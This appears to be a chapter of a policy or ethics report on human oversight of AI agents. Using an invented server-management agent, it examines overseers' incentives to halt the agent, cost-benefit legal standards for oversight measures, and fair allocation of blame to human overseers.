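So far the overseer has wanted to intervene, and her employer has discouraged her. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, considers overseers whose own motives are unreliable. They may be bored, short of time or acting out of self-interest, and auditors may go easy on a company that could hire them again. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions, such as elections and courts, do not rely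 on officials being trustworthy. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

- *Justification.* An organisation should justify its use of an AI system and test whether its overseers are effective, including how incentives affect them.
- *Periodical mandates.* Auditors should rotate so that they don't depend on one client, though rotation may cost them expertise.
- *Collective decisions.* Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and they may correct each other's mistakes.
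- *Limited competence.* "Competence" here means official power. Dividing it among institutions lets them check one another.
- *Justiciability and accountability.* People affected by a decision should be able to appeal, and overseers might be liable for intentional or negligent failures.
- *Transparency.* The public should learn how oversight works, how well overseers perform and whether a person is really involved.

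Laux expects each principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but he is less certain that collective decisions or divided powers would make overseers more competent. He wrote mainly about public institutions.

Two of these principles could make the server overseer's position worse if a company applied them. If she is liable for harm she misses but her employer punishes her for halting the agent, she is at risk whatever she does. Accountability should therefore extend to managers who discourage stops. And if collective decisions mean that two people must agree to a stop, she loses the practical authority to stop the agent herself. The company can avoid this by letting one person stop the agent but requiring two to restart it, one of whom isn't responsible for output. This prevents a frightened or careless colleague from blocking a stop and a hurried manager from reversing one alone.

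Overseers' good intentions also depend on how the job feels. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading everything again, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant looked for answers that had been given too many points and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly and had a better experience.

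The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. They felt less in control when they were unsure who had the right to decide. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test because it drew them back into grading. The researchers turned these results into twelve points for designers to consider, such as showing overseers the effect of their interventions.

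No participant had a job at stake or needed to stop a system, so the workshops cannot show what would give an overseer the courage to stop one. But they show that intervening can feel unpleasant even when nobody will punish it. The server company could show its overseer which customers' records her interventions had saved, because if she sees only the agent's lost running time, every stop will look harmful.

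### The cost of unjustified stops

A company that protects every good-faith stop will pay for some unnecessary ones. Suppose halting the server agent for half an hour costs $3,000 in delayed work, and a serious fault would cost customers $60,000 if the agent kept running. A halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 5%. If the overseer always stopped the agent when the chance was exactly 5%, 19 of every 20 stops would turn out to be unnecessary, though her decisions would still be reasonable.

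Her own incentives may be very different. Suppose she loses a $500 bonus for an unnecessary stop, and a missed fault would cost her the equivalent of $1,000 in blame and lost prospects. If p is the chance of a fault, stopping costs her 500(1 − p) on average and carrying on costs her 1,000p, so it is in her interest to stop only if p is above one third. If an unnecessary stop would instead cost her a job worth $40,000 to her, she would have to be about 98% sure there was a fault.

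If she faced no penalty for unnecessary stops but was still blamed for missed faults, she would gain by halting the agent on the slightest suspicion. Three needless halts a night would cost the company $9,000, and colleagues might stop taking her seriously. A needless halt of a system that a hospital relies on could also hurt patients.

The company should first make stops less disruptive, for example by letting the overseer pause only the agent's deletions while its other work continues. It should also tell her what each investigation found, so that she learns which suspicions were sound. If she keeps stopping the agent for poor reasons, retraining is a better response than a fine, though she may eventually prove unsuited to the post. Punishment makes sense only for bad faith, such as halting the agent to get an evening off. Whoever judges this should consider what she could see at the time,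 and should not be the manager whose targets she disrupted.

### How an outsider can test the authority

An inspector can start with the record of overrides, which should show who stopped the agent, whether anyone else had to approve, and who restarted it and how soon. If a manager restarted it within two minutes every time, nobody had time to investigate the cause. A record with no stops is hard to interpret, because the agent may be reliable or the overseers may be afraid. The inspector should also list the serious faults that an overseer could have seen and ask, in confidence, why nobody intervened. The Chemical Safety Board learned from interviews that people at Chevron were reluctant to intervene, which a list of stops could not have shown.

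The inspector can then compare the pay, shifts, promotions and departures of the people who used their authority with those of similar colleagues over the following year. Small numbers limit what this can prove. If 10% of staff normally leave each year and three of the ten people who stopped the agent have left, the probability of at least that many departures by chance is about 7%. That is enough to justify reading their files and interviewing them, but not to conclude that the company drove them out. If only one person has ever stopped the agent, the inspector has to examine that case in detail.

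A drill can test authority that nobody has used yet. The inspector stages a realistic fault at a busy time, when halting the agent looks expensive, and watches whether the overseer halts it and how her manager reacts. The timing matters because the workers at Richmond had no trouble stopping cheap jobs.

All this requires access that outsiders often lack. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company that has punished an overseer is unlikely to volunteer the evidence, so an inspector needs a legal right to see personnel files as well as the agent's logs.

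## How much capacity designers must build

The server company could slow its agent, lengthen the undo period, hire more overseers, rewrite the approval requests and pay for practice and drills. Together these measures might cost more than the agent saves, and some would add almost nothing once others were in place. Under British safety law's standard of *reasonable practicability*, a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

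### The standard in British law

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners use). An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the failure, according to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner need not make the sacrifice if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must do this weighing before any accident, as Bampton (2025) points out in a presentation on the principle.

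The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, applies the same test under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Companies must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, this means a company must take a safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

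SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. This matters little for the burden of proof, because section 40 of the Act also requires defendants in criminal trials to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. It matters more for how large the disproportion must be. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on this, and HSE has no formula of its own. Its rules of thumb come from evidence it gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A measure could cost up to three times its benefit where the risk was to workers, twice where there was a low risk to the public, and ten times where that risk was high. These multipliers are called *disproportion factors*, and a factor of 2 means that a company must spend up to $2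 to prevent $1 of expected harm.

Some risks are too high to run, whatever it would cost to reduce them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. It treats the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A person's risk of death is broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, a company may run the risk only if it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

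These figures are guidelines, and some may change. HSE (2025) is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for inspectors in 2001, though it does not intend to change the principles behind the tolerability limits. Meanwhile, existing law already requires organisations to identify and manage the risks that AI poses in their workplaces, according to the minutes of a January board meeting (HSE, 2026).

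The 1974 Act protects health and safety, so it could apply to an agent that runs an electricity network but not to one that endangers only customers' accounts. The test suits both agents as a moral standard. Customers did not choose the risk that the company imposed on them, so a dollar of their losses should count for more than a dollar of the company's costs. The company also knows the agent's faults far better than its customers do, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

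### The server company's calculation

Suppose the server agent runs only during office hours, so one employee can fill each post. Six of the changes flagged in a year are harmful. Each costs customers $50,000 if the overseer reviews it too late and nothing if she reviews it in time.

1. By the earlier queue formula, she reviews 43% of flags too late. The customers' expected loss is therefore 6 × $50,000 × 43%, or about $130,000 a year.
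2. A second overseer would cost $150,000 a year and reduce the late share to 5%, which would save customers about $115,000. This fails a plain cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 2, however, the company must accept a cost of up to $230,000, so it owes the second overseer.
3. For $60,000 a year, the provider will extend the undo period to 30 minutes. The late share would fall to 0.7%, saving about $128,000, so the company owes this measure on either test.
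4. Once the longer undo period exists, the remaining expected loss is about $2,000. A second overseer could save no more than that, and even a factor of 10 would justify spending only $20,000 on her. The company no longer owes her to the customers.

The order in which the company considers the two measures matters. If it hires the second overseer first, only about $16,000 of expected loss remains. A factor of 2 justifies spending no more than $32,000 to remove that loss, so the company would refuse the longer undo period as too expensive. It would pay $150,000 a year instead of $60,000, and its customers would be worse protected.

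| Measures | Yearly cost to the company | Customers' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $130,000 |
| Second overseer | $150,000 | $16,000 |
| 30-minute undo period | $60,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | $210,000 | Almost nothing |

The company should therefore compare combinations of measures. It can discard any combination that costs more than another and protects customers less, which here rules out hiring the second overseer alone. It should then check whether the extra cost of each further increase in protection is grossly disproportionate to the extra benefit. British law allows this because, as HSE explains, the 1974 Act sets out what organisations must achieve but not how.

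The company can't avoid hiring a second overseer by pointing to an undo period that doesn't exist yet. If the provider needs nine months to build it, employing her for those months would cost $112,500 and save customers about $86,000, so with a factor of 2 the company must employ her until the work is finished. The result also depends on which harms the company counts. If every harmful change also costs customers $1,000 for each minute before someone reverses it, a second overseer would save another $25,500 a year by cutting the average time from six minutes to one minute and 45 seconds. With a factor of 6, the company would then have to hire her even with the longer undo period in place.

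The provider has to count the savings across all its customers. Suppose the longer undo period costs $1 million to build, and a new version of the agent will replace this one after a year. One customer company's savings of $128,000 would not justify that cost. But if 40 similar companies use the agent, the change prevents losses of about $5.1 million, and the provider has a duty to make it even on a plain cost-benefit test. A provider that compared the cost with one company's losses at a time could reject almost every improvement.

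The disproportion factor is easiest to defend for injuries and for harms like the leak of a medical record, which no payment can make secret again. An economist might object that instead of hiring a second overseer for $150,000, the company could pay customers the full $130,000 they expect to lose, and everyone would be better off. This is a good objection if the company pays every victim in full and money repairs the harm, but customers can't always prove that the agent damaged their records.

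### Other legal standards

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the risks and, if built into the system, "technically feasible". Taken literally, "technically feasible" does not depend on cost, since the 30-minute undo period would be just as feasible at $6 million as at $60,000. "Commensurate" presumably brings cost back in, because a measure that costs a hundred times as much as the harm it prevents is hardly in proportion to the risk. But the Act has no disproportion factor and does not specify how much extra weight safety should get. Article 9 does cover interactions between measures, by requiring providers to consider the combined effect of the Act's requirements when they choose how to manage risks.

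American product liability law often asks whether the seller could have used a *reasonable alternative design*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A rival agent with a 30-minute undo period would be strong evidence that a better design was available. Usually the injured person has to prove this, which is hard when only the provider knows how its agent stores old versions. In California, the injured person only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Both tests cover only the product, so a provider could pass them by selling a well-designed agent to a company that leaves one exhausted person in charge of it. American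 courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all.

Australian safety law uses the British test, and New South Wales now explicitly applies it to AI. Section 18 of the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires businesses to consider how likely and serious a harm is, what they ought to know about it and which remedies are available, before considering whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, reports on its page *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* that the amendment received assent on 18 February 2026. Under the amendment, businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of a "digital work system", defined as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

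A separate duty covers work that a digital system allocates. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) reproduces the version that the lower house passed, which requires businesses to consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. Union officials with entry permits who suspect a breach will be able to demand reasonable help in inspecting a system after giving at least 48 hours' notice.

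The main duties are not yet in force. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* states that they will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on the inspection power. So far only the provisions for writing those guidelines and reviewing the law have started. Other states may follow. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a press release by Australia's trade union federation, reports that a review of the country's model safety laws has called for a national strategy on AI that would address work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control.

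The New South Wales law would reverse the result of the server company's calculation. The automatic filter arguably allocates the overseer's work by sending her 30 flags an hour. A second overseer would halve that number, while a longer undo period would not change it. The company might therefore still have a duty to the overseer to add a second post, to protect her health, even after it no longer had that duty to its customers. But the company could also protect her health by making the filter less sensitive. That would expose customers to more unreviewed changes, and these new duties would not prevent it.

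The table below applies the standards to the same invented figures, ignoring the limits on which kinds of harm each covers. It includes Judge Hand's negligence formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents.

| Standard | Who must prove the case | Second overseer | 30-minute undo period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable practicability (Britain) | The company | Owed with a factor of 2, until the undo period is longer | Owed |
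| Hand formula (US negligence law) | The customer | Not owed | Owed |
| Reasonable alternative design (US product liability) | Usually the customer | Outside the test, which covers only the product | Probably owed |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider documents its own compliance | Arguably owed by the deployer as "support" | Owed if oversight is ineffective without it |
| New South Wales amendment | The prosecution | Possibly owed to the overseer | Not owed, since it leaves her workload unchanged |

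For oversight of AI, the British rule on who must prove the case may be more valuable than the British disproportion factor. The longer undo period passes every test that covers harm to customers, but under the American rules a customer would first have to find out that a longer period was possible and what it would have cost.

### Unknown probabilities and catastrophes

In practice, the figure of six harmful changes a year would be an estimate. HSE expects organisations to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, particularly when they use the figures to reject a measure. With a factor of 2, the server company owes the longer undo period if it expects at least two harmful changes a year. Without the longer undo period, it owes the second overseer if it expects at least four. A company that is unsure whether the true number is three or twelve can therefore order the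 longer undo period immediately.

Past incidents are a poor guide when they are this rare. If the true average is six a year, the company will record three or fewer in about one year in seven by chance. After such a year, it would wrongly conclude that a second overseer was too expensive.

Because the burden of proof is on the company, it can hardly show that a safeguard costs too much if it has never measured how often its agent goes wrong. But this burden should not oblige companies to guard against anything a critic could imagine. HSE does not require every measure that could possibly reduce a risk, "however theoretical". The company should have to produce an honest estimate of how often its agent goes wrong, with a plausible range. It can improve that estimate by planting test changes and reviewing a sample of unflagged changes.

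Catastrophes are harder to deal with. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, which is less than the routine losses in the example. A factor of 10 would justify spending up to $1 million a year on it. The company must count the full $1 billion, even if it owns only $5 million and would go bankrupt long before paying its victims in full.

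Tolerability limits add a protection that expected costs can't provide. If the agent ran an electricity network and had a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing an accident that killed 50 people, the company would have to reduce the risk or switch the agent off, whatever the cost. However, the limits depend on accurate risk estimates. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets* describes such targets in its full title as "misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied", and it is about industrial plants, which engineers understand much better than AI agents. No one can tell a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 20,000 for an agent that changes every month. When the worst outcome is this bad, the company should rely on measures that limit the possible damage, such as denying the agent access to the switches that supply hospitals.

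Others complain that reasonable practicability demands too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, reported that many of the people it consulted wanted a re-evaluation of how the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle works in practice. It later recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, according to Nuclear Engineering International. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) reports that the government supported all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. The government also accepted that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", in the words of UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). The nuclear regulator, ONR, expects new methods to be in full use by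 mid-2027, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

Nuclear operators have added safeguards for decades. The server company has only one overseer and a five-minute undo period, so it is far from overcautious. The complaint is still a good reason to keep the paperwork short. HSE does not expect a detailed analysis for most decisions, and the server company's calculation fits on one page.

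### Profit, custom and competition

The test lets a company count lost profits among the costs it weighs against other people's safety. UKOPA (2006), a presentation to British pipeline operators, includes business losses from a shutdown among the costs of a safety measure. Suppose the server company makes $1 from each change. Slowing the agent from 600 to 400 changes an hour would cost it about $416,000 a year in office hours and save customers about $93,000. With a factor of 2, the company would not have to slow the agent, because the cost is more than twice the savings. If it made only ten cents from each change, it would have to. The more profitable the agent is, the less the company has to slow it down, even though the customers' records are worth the same.

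This is uncomfortable but less damaging than it looks, because high profits excuse the company only from measures that reduce the agent's output. The longer undo period doesn't reduce output, so high profits don't excuse the company from providing it. Some of the profit may also come from a service that the customers at risk want. Where the people at risk get nothing from the agent, as when it handles data about strangers, the company should use a higher factor.

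The result can also depend on how a company counts its own savings. Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 a year, prevents $30,000 of harm to customers and saves the company $30,000 in repairs. HSE subtracts the company's saving from the cost, which leaves $70,000. With a factor of 2, the $30,000 benefit to customers justifies spending only $60,000, so the company does not owe the safeguard. But UKOPA (2025) notes that some organisations count such savings as a benefit. The factor then applies to the whole $60,000, which justifies spending $120,000, so the company owes the safeguard. HSE's method is more principled, since benefits get extra weight because other people bear the harm. A company should still have to state which method it used, and it must not leave out its savings.

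Industry custom could set the benchmark too low if every company gave its overseer five minutes. HSE starts from good practice, by which it means standards the regulator has recognised as satisfying the law, not whatever most firms do. For a new technology with no such standards, a company must compare risk and cost from first principles. American law reached a similar position in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible.

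If a few firms do more than the law requires, the rest need not follow. HSE also accepts that replacing old equipment may cost too much, though partial upgrades may still be due. Software providers can seldom make this argument, because they can send an improvement to every customer at once.

A company may argue that it would lose business to less careful rivals. Suppose that hiring the second overseer would raise its prices and cost it $100,000 a year in lost profit. With her salary, the total is $250,000, which is more than the $230,000 that a factor of 2 requires the company to accept. But rivals would gain at least part of that profit, whereas the loss of customers' records benefits nobody. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* excludes payments that only move money from one party to another when it values injuries, and the same reasoning suggests excluding profit that only moves to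 a competitor. With that profit excluded, the company is again required to hire the second overseer.

A firm close to bankruptcy is not excused either, because the Edwards test requires it to weigh the cost against the risk, not against its finances.

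## Whether the added capacity makes it fair to hold overseers responsible

A company that has paid $60,000 for a longer undo period will expect its overseer to use it, and may be quicker to blame her when a harmful change gets through. Before she had the longer period, blaming her would often have been unfair in a way that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* protects an automated system by putting the blame for its failure on the nearest operator, who had little control over the system.

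### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected and left the pilots to fly. The computers also stopped protecting the plane against a stall (a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. His colleague tried to take over, but only one of them could fly at a time, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

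The stall warning then misled the pilots. When the wings reached an angle of 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules encourage this. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. This one met that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. US rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers control. The two junior pilots had spent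 most of their flying hours in planes of this kind, where they mainly monitored the systems.

Elish wrote about public perceptions, particularly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. A French court has since ruled on the companies. On 21 May 2026 it convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, according to the key points published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The court's list of faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), reads much like a list of missing oversight capacity:

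- Airbus did not provide a message that explained the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- It had not introduced its stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
- It underrated the danger of the sensor failure and was slow to inform airlines about it.
- Air France did not train its crews for this failure, and it made too little use of reports from crews who had met it in 2008 and 2009.

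The court rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash, but it didn't find that the pilots had made no mistakes. Experts thought the crew could still have recovered the plane at 35,000 feet, and Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to do so. The companies' share of the responsibility is also still in dispute. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court acquitted both companies in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown how any negligence caused the crash, and that both said they would appeal the conviction to France's highest court. Airbus (2026) points out that the conviction contradicts the conclusions of the investigating judges who dismissed the case in 2019.

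Operators don't always get the blame for accidents. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, it took only days for a newspaper to quote the local police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove. The safety driver may well have been looking at a screen, so she may have deserved some blame, but the police chief could not yet have known how much. A company that wants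 to treat its overseer fairly should work out what she could see and do before it names anyone.

### Responsibility in proportion to ability and authority

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose judging such cases by whether a person's responsibility is commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. Ability includes the skill to perceive what the system is doing, choose a response and carry it out, as well as resources such as tools and time. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second limits his ability to control it, however well he drives. Authority alone is not enough. A manager with the final say on whom to hire does not really control the decision if he merely signs off an AI system's recommendations.

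The test comes from engineering research on highly automated vehicles, which relates the three quantities as follows:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The symbols compare sets of tasks, not amounts. A person should be responsible only for tasks she is allowed to do, and allowed to do only tasks she is able to do. It is unfair to hold her responsible for tasks she lacks the authority and ability to do, and letting her do tasks she isn't able to do is dangerous to everyone else. If the server company let an untrained overseer restore whole servers, its customers would be at greater risk than she would.

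Ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but the person still has to exercise it, and responsibility gives her a reason to. The engineers also distinguish authority to control a process from authority to change who controls it. The server overseer has the first kind when she undoes a change, but not the second, because she can't decide how many changes the agent makes or which ones the filter shows her. Responsibility for those decisions has to stay with the managers who can make them.

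The formula limits how much responsibility a person can have, but it doesn't set a minimum. Still, people who could easily have rescued someone and were free to do so are often held responsible for not trying. Similarly, each ability the company gives the overseer may make the overseer responsible for more.

In an eight-hour shift the agent makes 4,800 changes. By the earlier queue formula, they divide like this:

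| Changes in one shift | With a five-minute undo period | With a 30-minute undo period |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed in time | 136 | 238 |
| Flagged but reviewed too late | 104 | 2 |
| Never flagged | 4,560 | 4,560 |

With the five-minute period, a company that lists the overseer as responsible for every change fails the test badly, because she can review and undo fewer than 3% of them in time. The longer period raises that figure only to 5%, but it raises the share of flagged changes she can review in time from 57% to over 99%. The company can then fairly make her responsible for reviewing flagged changes, but not for all of the agent's changes.

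Time is only part of what she needs to be able to oversee the agent. She needs requests that show what a change would do, and enough practice to understand them. She must also have real authority to halt the agent. If the company lengthens the undo period but still fires people for halting the agent, her responsibility should not grow, because she has gained ability without the authority to use it.

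The test is less helpful when ability is partial. We can't simply say that an overseer who would catch half of the harmful changes is able or unable to catch the next one. Brennan and Southwood's standard, whether she would have a reasonable probability of success if she tried, is a better guide in such cases, though people will disagree about what counts as reasonable.

### What overseers feel and whom others blame

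A company might hope to learn whether it is fair to hold its overseers responsible by asking whether they feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how that feeling depends on the number of actions people can choose from. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short flight videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. On the last flight every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

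Participants who had only one action left felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had less effect on the outcome, yet they decided faster and more accurately. Among the other three groups, neither accuracy nor the feeling of responsibility differed significantly. All four groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so participants with one action felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the developer more responsible.

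The safest arrangement in the experiment was therefore the one that gave the overseer the least to be responsible for. A company may have good reason to choose it, but if it takes the decision away from her, it should also stop naming her as the person responsible for it.

How responsible people feel is also a poor guide to what they could have prevented. No choice would have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people with several options felt more responsible than people with one. This may be partly because they had made more mistakes on earlier flights. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers may leave users with pseudo-choices. Everyone in the experiment had one, the option to reject all the actions, and they used it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it could not help the drone. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and the researchers did not ask about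 the responsibility of the company that deployed the drone.

An overseer's reputation depends more on other people's judgments than on her own. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments in which a total of 780 people read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The system gives one patient too low a priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants judged the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

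In the first experiment, 260 participants each read one of three versions of a scenario. The nurse had to authorise the system's decisions in one, intervened only when necessary in another, and had in effect no control once the system was running in the third. Judgments of everyone involved were nearly the same in the first two versions. Removing the nurse's control made a very large difference to judgments of the nurse and a smaller one to judgments of the IT staff and the board.

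This is bad for the server overseer. She has five minutes to stop an action, while someone who approves each action in advance has no time limit. The public may not see much difference between the two roles.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three versions but also varied the system's design. In half of the stories, the system met two conditions for *meaningful human control* proposed by Van den Hoven and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio: it responded to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. In the other half, it did not meet these conditions. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the design failed the conditions, but they held the nurse no less responsible.

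The shift towards designers was modest, accounting for about 2% of the remaining variation in judgments of the IT staff and about 3% for the board. People were also reacting to a short story, and might judge differently after a full inquiry. But if the result holds more widely, an overseer can't rely on others to excuse her because the system was badly designed. The company would have to say publicly, preferably before any accident, what she can and cannot control.

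### Rules set before the agent acts

Some of the mismatch would disappear if overseers did more of their work when nobody was in a hurry. This is the proposal of Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, they argue, and reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent many harms. The person who delegates the work, whom they call the *principal*, should therefore write down in advance:

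- what the agent is for
- what it may and may not do
- what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case
- when it must hand a decision back to a person

The agent works within these rules, and the principal later inspects the record and revises the rules based on what she finds. She still intervenes during operation when the rules require it.

Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for her, and each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, and the leader neglects the people she has a duty to supervise. A reviewer who looked at one refusal at a time would find nothing wrong. Inspecting the whole week reveals the pattern, and the leader can then tell the agent to give students priority.

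Such rules appeal to the server company because they also cover the 4,560 changes per shift that no one reviews. Someone who requires the agent to copy customer records before deleting them has some control over all of these changes, as long as the agent obeys the rule.

The principal then has what Baum and colleagues call *strict moral answerability*. If the agent does harm of a kind that her role required her to guard against, she must explain and justify her rules to the people affected, even if she was not at fault. "Strict" is borrowed from law, where strict liability does not depend on fault. Answering for the harm does not mean accepting blame for it. She may show that her rules were right, that she could not reasonably have known of a gap in them, or that the harm was not hers to prevent, or she may simply apologise. She can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an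 excuse.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object to the strictness. On his view, people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that people can have this opportunity either at the moment of action, when they can react, or earlier, when they can take precautions against harm of that type. For example, a principal who could not have foreseen a particular leak could still have written rules against leaks.

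This is convincing for someone who wrote the rules, but less so for an overseer who joined the company last week and works under someone else's rules, since she had neither opportunity.

The proposal could move the moral crumple zone from the reviewer to the rule-writer. Suppose the server company names its overseer as the principal. She proposes that the agent should not change access permissions at night, when no one is watching, but the operations manager refuses because it would delay maintenance. A month later, an intruder gets in through a permission the agent changed at three in the morning. If she is answerable regardless of fault, she has to justify the absence of a rule she proposed.

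Baum and colleagues admit that an employer may constrain what the principal can write, so that her rules partly reproduce other people's decisions. They treat this as a limit of their framework, which they developed for a single person in charge of one or more agents, whereas most deployers are institutions. The commensurability test fills this gap because it applies to authority over rules as well as over actions. The manager had the power to accept or reject the rule, so he must explain why there was no such rule.

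With that correction, the proposal reduces the unfairness. Someone with a week to write a rule is much more likely to do it well than someone with five minutes to judge a change. Being asked for an explanation is also a lighter burden than being blamed, so long as the employer does not treat the explanation as an admission of fault. Nor must one person carry the whole burden, because the provider has to answer for the failure if the agent breaks an adequate rule. Baum and colleagues insist that the provider's responsibility does not reduce the principal's, so both can be fully answerable for the same harm.

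They also say that the system must be able to hold rules with reasons and exceptions, keep a record that a person can check against the rules, and take up revisions promptly. They think the evidence suggests that current agents do not yet do these things in any demanding sense. If a high-risk agent can't be overseen effectively without these abilities, they argue that its use should be postponed rather than the standard lowered. They leave open whether deploying it anyway would also breach Article 14 of the AI Act.

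Delaying deployment also harms people. The case for waiting is strongest where the deployer can't make the agent safe by restricting what it can access, and where people can do without it in the meantime. But it does imply that a company can't make an unmanageable system acceptable by finding someone willing to take responsibility for it.

### What added capacity cannot cure

Even an excellent overseer will miss something. Suppose six harmful changes a year reach the server overseer with plenty of time to review them, and she catches 95% of such changes when she is careful. She then has about a one in four chance of missing at least one in any year, and nearly a four in five chance over five years. If the company blames her for every miss, it will almost certainly blame a careful person eventually.

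When an overseer misses a harmful change, the miss is some evidence that she was careless, but not enough to hold her responsible. Suppose that one overseer in ten is careless and catches only half of the harmful changes, while the others catch 95%. When a harmful change gets through, the probability that the overseer on duty was careless rises from 10% to about 53%. That is a good reason to examine how she reviewed the change, but it does not justify punishing her without that examination.

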